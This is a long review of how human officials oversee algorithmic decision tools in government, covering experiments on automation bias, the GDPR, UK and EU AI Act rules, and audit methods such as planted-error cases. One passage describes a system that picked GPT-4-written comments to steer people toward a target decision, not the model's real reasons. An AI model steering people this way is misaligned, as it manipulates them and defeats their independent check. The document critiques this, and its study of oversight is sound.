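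McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, keep a person in charge of every decision and change the advice instead. Their reasoning is that a recommendation matters only when it changes what the person does:

value of advice = share of decisions it changes × average benefit of those changes

A conventional tool recommends whatever is best on average for all the cases it treats as alike, including those the person would have got right without it. McLaughlin and Spiess instead propose recommending what is best for the cases in which the person is unsure.

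In an invented example, a hiring tool has data on each applicant's personality type, and the manager knows which job each applicant wants. Of 100 applicants of one type, 40 want engineering jobs, and all 40 would be good hires. The other 60 want different jobs, and only 20 of them would be good hires. Since 60 of the 100 would be good, a conventional tool recommends hiring people of this type. The manager already knows to hire the engineers, and if she follows the tool for everyone else, she makes 60 correct decisions. If the tool instead recommends against hiring this type, and she overrides it for the engineers, she makes 80 correct decisions.

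McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with a similar game and 1,083 online participants.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Conventional | 76.2% |
| Designed for the cases in which people are unsure | 81.6% |
| Conventional, but silent for some applicants | 78.8% |

The algorithm deciding alone would have been right 76% of the time, as would a perfectly rational person using only her own information. People using the best design did better than both, a result called complementarity. A more complex version, in which the algorithm also sometimes gave no recommendation, should in theory have done even better but did not, probably because it was harder to use.

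This design is risky because it depends on officials overriding the tool's advice in the right cases. If the manager in the example followed the advice for engineers too, she would make only 40 correct decisions. Participants had seen exactly how the tool worked, and about a third of the people who began the survey could not take part because they failed an initial comprehension test. Poland's job counsellors, who rarely changed a profile, would have been the wrong users for such a tool. An agency would also find it awkward to explain to a claimant why its software recommended refusing her when the software's best prediction favoured her.

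Silence is easier to defend, especially where, as in Amin and colleagues' model, the advice would mostly repeat what the official already knows.

A tool can adapt its reasons as well as its recommendations. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with a recommendation from a simple statistical model. GPT-4, a language model, then wrote a comment on how each fact about the person might support that recommendation. Decisions did not improve significantly when participants saw all the comments at once or one at a time in random order. Li and colleagues then built a system that predicted how each comment would affect the participant and showed only those it expected to help. This system made decisions more accurate and reduced over-reliance on the recommendations.

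This result should make an agency uneasy. The system set a target decision by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone, then chose comments to steer her towards it. Those comments were not the statistical model's real reasons. If the target is wrong, the system steers her towards a mistake, and her agreement is no longer an independent check.

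Adapting to the person can also be done more openly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Krakowski and colleagues with a drug company's sales staff. Tailoring the procedures, training and incentives that accompanied an AI tool to each person's style of thinking improved sales performance. Without this tailoring, staff could end up worse off than with no tool.

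### Feedback and training

In Jones and colleagues' study, participants learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only when they saw the correct answers. Feedback can also make people rely on a tool more. In an online experiment with 754 managers (attributed to Dargnies and colleagues in the *Management Science* overview), telling them how well they had chosen workers raised the share who left hiring to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. Many of the managers had been overconfident. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city might have benefited from similar feedback.

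People need to know where a tool makes mistakes, not just that it makes them. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants first practised with immediate feedback and saw the AI fail in about a fifth of the practice mazes, but they still accepted many wrong answers in the large mazes.

A list of the tool's inputs is an easy way to give officials part of what they need to judge its advice. The overview describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people forecasting demand tended to give the algorithm's advice the same weight every time, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used helped them depart from its advice in the right cases. This fits what happened in child protection, where supervisors in the Colorado trial knew what their score covered and some Douglas County workers did not.

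Feedback on individual decisions takes more work, because somebody has to find out what the right decision was. Appeals are an easy source, but they are skewed because claimants rarely challenge payments they should not have received. An official who learns only from appeals will therefore hear about wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, and may become too lenient. To avoid this, an agency would have to recheck a sample of approvals too.

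### One benefit claim, step by step

Suppose a cleaner applies to an agency for housing benefit, which has an income limit of £1,400 a month. The agency uses a tool that reads documents and can recommend approval or refusal. The tool's screen might work as follows.

1. The official opens the claim and sees the conditions for benefit, such as residence, household and income. Under each are the passages the tool has found, with links to the original pages, and a note of any document it could not read. There is no recommendation yet. Under income she sees that the cleaner's employer paid her £1,650 in March.

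2. A line at the top lists what the tool uses, which is payslips, bank statements and earlier claims. It does not use the interview, in which the cleaner mentioned some back pay.

3. The official records a first view on income, the only condition in doubt, with one click. She enters "eligible". Asking for a view on every condition would take time that she needs for checking.

4. The tool now recommends refusal. It advises on income because the agency's tests found that it corrects officials' arithmetic. It never advises on who lives in the household, because officials learn more about that from interviews. There the screen reads "not assessed", so that she doesn't mistake silence for approval.

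5. The reason appears without a click: "March income £1,650, limit £1,400", with the payments highlighted on the bank statement. One of them is £300 of back pay for the previous twelve months. Under the agency's rules this counts as £25 a month, so her income is £1,375 and she qualifies. The official finds the mistake in a minute. If the reason had been "income: strong negative factor", she would have had to work through the whole claim.

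6. She approves the claim. Accepting the recommendation would have required the same one-line reason as overriding it, so disagreement costs her nothing extra. The agency adds "counts back pay as a single month's income" to a list of known errors that appears beside the income condition from then on.

The support for these choices is uneven.

| Choice | Who took part in the closest tests |
|---|---|
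| Passages before any recommendation | Online raters |
| Recording a first view | Online participants |
| Advice on some conditions only | Online participants |
| A reason the official can check against the file | Online participants and working loan evaluators |
| Showing the reason without a click | Online participants |
| Listing the tool's inputs | Child protection teams in Colorado and participants in forecasting experiments |
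| Feedback on past decisions | Online participants, including managers |

Only listing the tool's inputs is supported by evidence from government officials, and that evidence is indirect. The Colorado teams learned what their score was based on as part of a larger package, so the effect of knowing this can't be separated from the rest. Giving a checkable reason has the next best support, because the loan evaluators were doing their real jobs. Recording a first view has the weakest case, because forcing failed in the experiment on violence risk and the step adds time to every claim. An agency short of staff could reasonably leave it out.

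## What do laws on human oversight expect of officials?

Few laws specify what an agency must show on an official's screen. Most require only that a person take part in the decision and be free to reject the tool's advice, leaving it to that person to use this freedom well. The European Union has gone further and explicitly addressed automation bias in a statute. But its rules on overseeing high-risk tools will not apply until December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their existing tools comply.

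### Three kinds of rule

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green found three approaches, each of which assumes that officials will behave in a certain way.

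| Approach | Documents | Behaviour it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person who takes part in a decision influences it |
| Insistence on human discretion | 14 | Officials who may override a tool do so in the right cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Officials who have authority and understand the tool weigh its advice against everything else |

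Poland's job counsellors took part in every case but changed only 0.58% of the profiles, so taking part does not guarantee influence. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking than to use their discretion, although Allegheny County's hotline workers did disregard many faulty scores. Explanations do not guarantee "meaningful" input, because they often make people more likely to agree with a tool whether or not it is right. Green adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a tool's output.

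Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require now looks a little too strong. The Colorado teams that could see a risk score seem to have done better than those that could not, and loan evaluators overrode their algorithm more wisely when they saw the reasons for its output. But both groups also knew enough about their cases to judge the tool's output, and a rule that gives an official the final decision does not ensure that the official has such knowledge.

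None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines it, though they agree that rubber-stamping does not qualify.

### When is a decision automated?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, served as a model for many of the laws in Green's largest group. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, with several exceptions. On a literal reading, the article does not apply if an official clicks "approve".

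In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned that fully and partly automated decisions carry similar risks of discrimination. People may rubber-stamp a computer's advice because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise, or follow it to reduce their own responsibility. European data protection authorities also said in their GDPR guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture.

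The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scored each person's creditworthiness, and a bank employee formally decided whether to lend. *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the court held the score itself to be a fully automated decision because the lender relied on it so heavily. By the same logic, a welfare agency's risk score might count as a fully automated decision if officials nearly always follow it.

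This closes part of the loophole, but it makes the law depend on whether officials are deferring to the tool. That is hard to establish, because a high acceptance rate could also mean that the tool is good. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is in effect automated, which gives an agency a reason to encourage overrides regardless of their quality. Under that guidance, the ICE officers' frequent overrides of release recommendations would have counted in their agency's favour.

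Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that the law is wrong to divide decisions into automated and human ones. In their view, human decisions are valued in law on the assumption that they will be fair and of good quality, but officials who rely too much on a machine may make decisions that are neither. University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* (2024), a description of their joint project, states that Article 22 explicitly does not cover decision-support systems. Since the SCHUFA ruling, that is no longer safe to assume, at least where somebody relies heavily on a score.

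Their objection to the two categories holds even if automation bias is uncommon, because it requires only that some officials add nothing to some decisions. This seems to have happened in Poland. They also suggest that a support system could make decisions worse overall. That is a separate claim, and whether it is true depends on the tool. An official who defers to an accurate tool may make better decisions than she would alone, even though she has not exercised the judgment the law put her there to exercise.

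### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Most of the act's data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 plans for commencement*. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test can change without another act.

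The act also relaxed the old rule. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards." An organisation that uses software alone to make a significant decision about someone must tell them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

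The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance issued for consultation in March, covers how to tell whether a decision falls under these rules. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the law expects employers to involve a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. The Polish counsellors would have met both conditions, although they had little time to check a profile and almost never changed one. Chambers also says that the involvement must be "active and genuine", and a regulator who took those words seriously would have to ask about caseloads as well as authority.

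Practice seems to vary widely. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence of inconsistent implementation. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO looked at more than 30 employers and found that they often used recruitment tools without effective human oversight. Oversight in government departments may be better or worse.

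The four safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Suppose a woman's asylum caseworker relies on a software summary that leaves out the soldiers' visit. If the caseworker's involvement counts as meaningful, these provisions do not require the Home Office to tell her anything about the software. If software had refused her claim without any human involvement, she would have a right to be told and to contest the decision. An agency can therefore avoid the safeguards by adding just enough human involvement to count as meaningful.

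She might still ask a court for judicial review, in which British judges examine whether a public body acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, note that many government systems are only partly automated, so courts will have to review decisions that officials made with a tool's help. Zerilli, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the public sector, warns that automation bias may have legal consequences for the department as well as for the people it serves. But a claimant would have to know about the tool and show that the caseworker had relied on it instead of thinking about her case.

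### Awareness as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that public bodies use in asylum, education and criminal proceedings. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

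Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, so it does not mention algorithm aversion. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament cited experiments and said that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case. The final act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out a law's purposes, leave out that explanation.

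Article 14 seems to be based on the assumption that people who know about a bias can resist it, but the evidence for this is poor. The airline pilots trusted a false fire message despite a reminder beforehand, and the Greek teachers accepted the AI's harsh marks despite distrusting AI. Knowing about a bias also does not give the official with 40 cases a day more time, so 26 of them would still go unchecked.

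The act also places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias only on the provider, which is at best one of the two parties that matter. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the design of the screen among the causes of this bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency, which the act calls the deployer, controls most of the rest. The agency does have to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

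A provider could try to comply with Article 14 by adding a notice to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and regulators should instead read the article as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely. Their reading would make a better rule, though it stretches the word "aware". They also warn that a provider worried about automation bias might make its tool flag every recommendation as doubtful, which would lead officials to reject good advice too. Such warnings would be the wrong remedy for most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges.

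Enforcement will also be difficult. To prove that an overseer was biased, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which often nobody knows. The regulator would also need records of many decisions, because one bad decision would not establish a bias.

For now the question is academic, because the duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It sets these dates:

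| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are regulated products or safety components of them | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that predate these duties, if nobody significantly changes their design | 2 August 2030 |

An asylum agency that starts using a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. The amendment also relaxes a training duty that took effect in 2025. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

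### Canada and the United States

North American rules mostly require human discretion. The version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making in Green's 2021 survey required federal agencies to build human intervention into any decision likely to have a high or very high impact, and to leave the final decision to a person. This rested on the assumption that the person would notice the system's mistakes.

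A 2020 Washington State law let agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The word "meaningful" matters because reviewers can trust a system too much. Green cites a study in which London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. At the federal level, a 2020 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how agencies should work, also stressed that superficial oversight is not enough.

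In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The court required the scores to come with a written list of concerns about the tool, and it relied on judges' discretion to deal with errors. The Indiana Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2010.

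Green regards this as a contradiction, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and is useless if it may only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway. This argument is slightly too simple, since a score can influence a sentence without determining it, much as the lawyers and police officers in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment moved part of the way towards the advice they received. But the court gave judges no guidance on how much influence a score should have. It told them that the tool was valuable but might be inaccurate or biased, and left them to work out what that meant for each defendant.

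### Do overseers correct a discriminatory system?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested whether human oversight achieves one of the aims of Article 14. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 "applicants", members of the public in Italy and Germany, add up numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

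In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Those with the generic system read beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians.

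Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, and the result supports that conclusion. The generic system influenced choices despite the warning, which is discouraging for a law that relies on awareness. The experiment can't show whether the warning helped a little, because everyone who used the generic system received it.

But these participants did not defer much to the systems. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever system they had. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. Participants discounted the fair system just as heavily as the discriminatory one, so discrimination does not seem to have been the reason, although a professional who has just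 read that a system discriminates has good reason to discount it.

The participants' reluctance to follow the recommendations probably also made the generic system less harmful, because following it every time would have carried its strong bias toward men into the results. Oversight here seems to have weakened the effects of both the discriminatory system and the fair one, without correcting either. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

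The experiment paid participants for picking strong performers, not for treating applicants equally. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Officials with a legal duty of equal treatment might behave differently, but only if their managers rewarded equal treatment. Although the Commission proposed Article 14 in 2021, its summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that deals with the biases of both people and software.

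### Whom do these rules protect?

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules do harm. They reassure the public that a flawed tool is safe, and when something goes wrong, they shift the blame from the people who bought the tool to the junior staff who used it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

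Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the police department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bear more responsibility than the officers, because they chose to use such a system in a city with a large Black population even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

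Blame can be shared, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that people who follow a machine without looking at readily accessible contrary evidence are plausibly negligent. The Detroit officers may have been negligent in this way. That is harder to say of the official with 40 cases a day, who has no time to check most of them. To assign blame fairly, a law would have to take into account who set her caseload.

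Green's claim that these rules legitimise bad tools is plausible but hard to prove. The documents show agencies using oversight as a defence. Allegheny County, for instance, said its tool had few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. This was only partly true, since workers resisted many faulty scores but followed others. Nobody knows whether the county would have given up the tool if it could not have cited its workers' discretion. To find out, researchers would need to compare what agencies buy in places with and without such rules.

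Defenders of human oversight reply that accuracy is not its only purpose. *Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* connects oversight with fairness, understood as accountability and empathy, and traces this link to the EU court's rulings on SCHUFA and on airline passenger data. On this view, a person who loses her benefits should be able to explain herself to someone who can understand her and is accountable for the result. That would matter even if the official made as many mistakes as the software. This view is also a reason to reject the stricter position of Walter (2023), who argued in a policy brief on the draft AI Act that agencies should use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm.

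This is the best argument for keeping a named official, and evidence about error rates can't refute it. But it justifies only oversight that gives people a hearing. Unemployed people in Poland met a counsellor face to face but had no right of appeal. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after a solely automated decision. Many people will not know about that right or have the means to use it, and those who use it may go without the money while they wait.

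The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgment and does not want to remove the official. Green objects to treating the official's presence as proof that somebody is catching the tool's mistakes. The defenders have no answer to this objection, because their argument concerns dignity, not errors. None of the policies Green surveyed required an agency to test, before adopting a tool, how well its staff would work with it.

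## How can an agency check the oversight itself?

Green would require such a test before any agency adopts a tool, and would make the results public. Agencies also have to keep testing afterwards, because the figure they can collect most easily, the share of recommendations their staff override, is a poor guide to whether the overrides are right. An agency can learn more by having someone decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the tool's advice, and by giving staff invented cases that contain known errors. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is trying out a machine-learning model to pick benefit claims for review, does not appear to have published results from either check.

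### Approval before use

Green calls this proposal institutional oversight. It puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must assume that human oversight does not work until evidence shows that it does.

The agency would first write a report on whether it should use the tool for the decision. Green would ban some tools, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate they were. For other tools, whether to use them depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests of accuracy and fairness support the tool.

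| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy tool | Mostly the tool, perhaps with some supervision | Mostly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the tool will work together, the report must also contain evidence that they can. The agency would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then run experiments with its own practitioners. It would adopt the tool only if decisions improved and staff could do the checking expected of them. It would also plan how to monitor staff later, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

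The agency would then publish the report, and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests "notice and comment", in which an American agency publishes a proposed regulation, collects comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

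Laboratory experiments are the weakest part of this plan. The best evidence that a risk score helped people, the fall in children's injuries in Colorado, came from live use. Results can also vary by task. Making people answer before they saw the AI's advice helped when they were judging photographs of meals, but not when they were making decisions about psychiatric patients. A laboratory test can rule out a tool that confuses its users, but the agency would then need approval for a limited live trial, and again for full use.

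### Cost, delay and capture

Notice and comment can be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles. It took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, and they could not review each one that way.

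Green would review only high-stakes tools. Agencies class 445 of their uses, about 12%, as "high-impact". One report covers every decision made with a tool, so the cost per case falls as the tool handles more cases. Caputo suggests keeping a reusable dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and requiring a new process only when a change to the model amounts to a change in the rule it applies. This would save a lot of work, but changes in staffing should also require a new process. If an agency doubles its staff's caseloads, its old evidence about human oversight is worth little, even though the model is the same.

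Delay also harms children if the tool works, because injuries it would have prevented still happen while the agency waits for approval. But before testing, nobody knows whether the tool would help or harm them. A limited trial provides some of any benefit early and produces evidence for deciding whether to use the tool more widely.

Capture is harder to prevent. The agency that wants the tool writes the report, probably with help from the company selling it, and benefit claimants rarely have the time or expertise to reply. Publishing more information does not solve this by itself. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. Auditors and academics had already found that such registers disclose too little to be useful or are too technical for citizens. For the study, eight people from the city's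 staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups mapped a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. They identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including that people might be unable to contest wrongful decisions.

Eight participants are too few to establish how serious those hazards are, but the exercise supports giving detailed information to people whose job is scrutiny. Dutch municipal ombudsmen report to the city council, and the city has to cooperate with their investigations. If an ombudsman or public auditor chose the sample of cases and kept the answers to the test cases, the agency would find it much harder to design a test that made its oversight look good.

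Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their tools against set standards. This would give agencies a strong reason to audit, but the benefit would depend on what the audits measure. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that pilots and audits of fraud-detection tools should examine how people use them as well as whether the model is accurate. If courts deferred to audits of the model alone, an agency could cite an audit to reassure people, as it now cites human oversight, even though nobody had tested how officials use the tool.

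### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is easy to report because software usually records overrides automatically, but it doesn't show whether officials overrode the right recommendations. For example, a tool might make 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and officials might override 50. If only 10 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, officials accepted 40 wrong recommendations and rejected 40 correct ones, even though the number of overrides matched the number of errors.

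| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials accepted it | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Officials overrode it | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The officials let through 40 of the tool's mistakes and added 40 of their own, so 80 decisions were wrong. If the agency had followed every recommendation, 50 would have been wrong. With 50 overrides, officials could have made anywhere from 0 wrong decisions, if they had overridden only the tool's mistakes, to 100, if they had overridden only correct recommendations.

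When there are only two possible decisions, overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. But the agency may consider some mistakes worse than others. Suppose each of the 10 good overrides saved a child from danger, each of the 40 bad ones caused a needless investigation, and the agency considers missing a child in danger four times as bad as investigating needlessly. Then the overrides did as much good as harm.

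Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous, since a fall could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking its recommendations. An extreme figure, such as Poland's, is still a good reason to investigate, as is a large gap between two offices with similar cases.

### Deciding a sample again

To estimate how many mistakes get through, an agency can draw a random sample of accepted recommendations and have a second official decide each case from the original file. This official should not see the recommendation or the first official's decision, because she might stay too close to either one, as the Greek teachers did.

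Suppose the agency does this with 400 cases and finds 16 mistakes, or 4%. The usual formula for a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true rate for about 95 samples in 100, gives

4% ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) = 4% ± 1.9%

so the true rate is probably between 2% and 6%. If the agency accepts 100,000 recommendations a year, it is letting through somewhere between 2,000 and 6,000 mistakes. That is imprecise, but it is enough to contradict a manager who believes there are hardly any. To halve the width of the interval, the agency would need four times as many cases.

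A large agency has enough staff to do this work. If a full decision takes 20 minutes, as it did for the official with 40 cases a day, the sample takes one person about 19 working days.

But the second official makes mistakes too. Suppose she is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of her colleague. She will then disagree with the original decision in about 34 of the 400 cases, although only 16 of those 400 decisions were wrong. If the agency counted every disagreement as a mistake in the original decision, it would report more than twice the true number. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements, without knowing which decision was the original. Even then, the agency will miss mistakes that both officials make, for instance because a document never reached the file.

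The agency also has to sample its overrides. In the example with 1,000 cases, 4.2% of the accepted recommendations were wrong, compared with 5% of all recommendations. An auditor who looked only at accepted cases would conclude that the officials were helping. Half of the wrong decisions were among the 50 overrides, which are few enough that the agency can decide them all again.

### Cases with planted errors

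An agency can test how many wrong recommendations its staff catch by writing 50 cases with known errors and slipping them into the ordinary workload. This is quicker than checking a random sample. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the agency would have to decide about 1,000 cases again to find 50 errors. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

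If officials catch 30 of the 50, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The agency can put this range into the earlier formula for mistakes that get through, e × (1 − s). If the tool errs in 5% of cases, officials would miss errors in 1.3% to 2.7% of all cases. The agency could not tell from this test whether the catch rate is 50% or 70%, but it could rule out 90%.

A badly designed test will overstate how well staff catch errors. People find more errors when errors are common, so the agency should scatter its 50 test cases among several thousand real ones instead of holding a test day. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including omissions. This is difficult because whoever writes the cases can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so the agency still needs random samples to discover the others. Some test cases should contain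 correct recommendations that look odd, since otherwise an official could get a perfect score by overriding everything.

Planted cases must never affect real claimants. An agency should not put a false recommendation into a live claim, even if it plans to correct it later, because an official who misses the error could stop someone's rent money before the correction arrives. The agency has to invent the claimants or base them on closed files with every identifying detail removed, and its software has to stop planted cases from triggering payments, letters or entries in real records. If the service has a waiting list, an invented family must not take a place on it.

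These precautions limit what the test can measure. A child protection caseworker who doubts a score may phone the child's school, but can't do so if the child is invented. The agency could have a colleague play the teacher, though similar arrangements would be impractical for many kinds of check.

Staff deserve some protection as well, since the agency is deceiving them. It can tell them beforehand that some cases will be tests, without saying which, and afterwards show each official what she missed. This would also give her some of the feedback that her ordinary work rarely provides. The agency should not use the results for discipline. With one or two test cases per person, an individual's score is mostly luck, and officials who feared a bad result might start overriding good recommendations to be safe.

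### Behaviour that changes with use

Officials may treat a tool differently after six months than in the first week. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed this possibility.

They recommend comparing people with different histories at the same date. Here are some invented results for one agency, six months after a trial begins.

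| Official's history with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 80% |
| Has just received it | 86% |
| Has had it for six months | 78% |
| Had it for six months and has just lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect of the tool is a gain of 6 points. The habituation effect, the difference between a practised user and a new one, is a loss of 8. These add up to the global effect, a loss of 2 points compared with never having the tool. The skilling effect is a loss of 6, because people who have relied on the tool do worse without it than those who never had it. In this example, an agency that tested the tool for a day would adopt it and end up with worse decisions. A short test can also undervalue a good tool, if officials distrust it at first and learn its strengths slowly.

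A longer trial can still mislead if it randomises cases, because using the tool for some cases may change how an official decides the others. In the example, the agency might compare 78% with 74% and report a gain of 4 points. The Wisconsin bail trial randomised cases. Its researchers found no effect of one case on the next, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising officials instead. Some would have the tool throughout, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at staggered dates. This avoids the bias, but officials differ so much from one another that the trial needs more of them than a small office has. The design also assumes that the tool stays the same during the trial and that officials do not affect one another's decisions, which is doubtful if they share a room. A large agency could randomise whole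 offices, but it would then need many of them.

Small agencies can at least repeat their tests every six months with new planted cases. In one Texas county, the effect of a risk tool soon faded, so a single test in the first few weeks would have been misleading.

### Caseloads and limits on overrides

If officials miss many planted errors, lack of time is one possible reason. The official with 40 cases a day has time to check 14 of them fully. With 33 cases a day she could check half, and with 21 she could check them all. Checking every case fully would therefore require nearly twice as many staff or much longer waits for claimants. Before hiring more staff, the agency could lower caseloads in a few randomly chosen offices and see whether officials there catch more planted errors.

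An agency with the opposite problem, too many bad overrides, might want to limit their number. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) analyse how a caseworker should use a fixed supply of overrides. In their model, two households compete for one place, and the default rule gives it to the more vulnerable one. The caseworker can override the rule if the other household would benefit more, but should do so only if the gain exceeds what the override would be worth later.

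Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. In half of all cases an override would achieve nothing, in a quarter it would gain 2 units of welfare, and in a quarter it would gain 10. Saving the override for the last decision is worth 3 units on average, so she should use it now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount would not change how often she overrides. That depends instead on how unequal the gains are. She should save her overrides if a few cases offer enormous gains, and use them early if the gains are all similar.

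They compare this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place people in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers overrode the default rule in favour of a type of housing more often when places in it had just opened up. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. This loosely fits the model, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern, and the researchers had to infer the default rule from past decisions. They also did not test an official limit on overrides.

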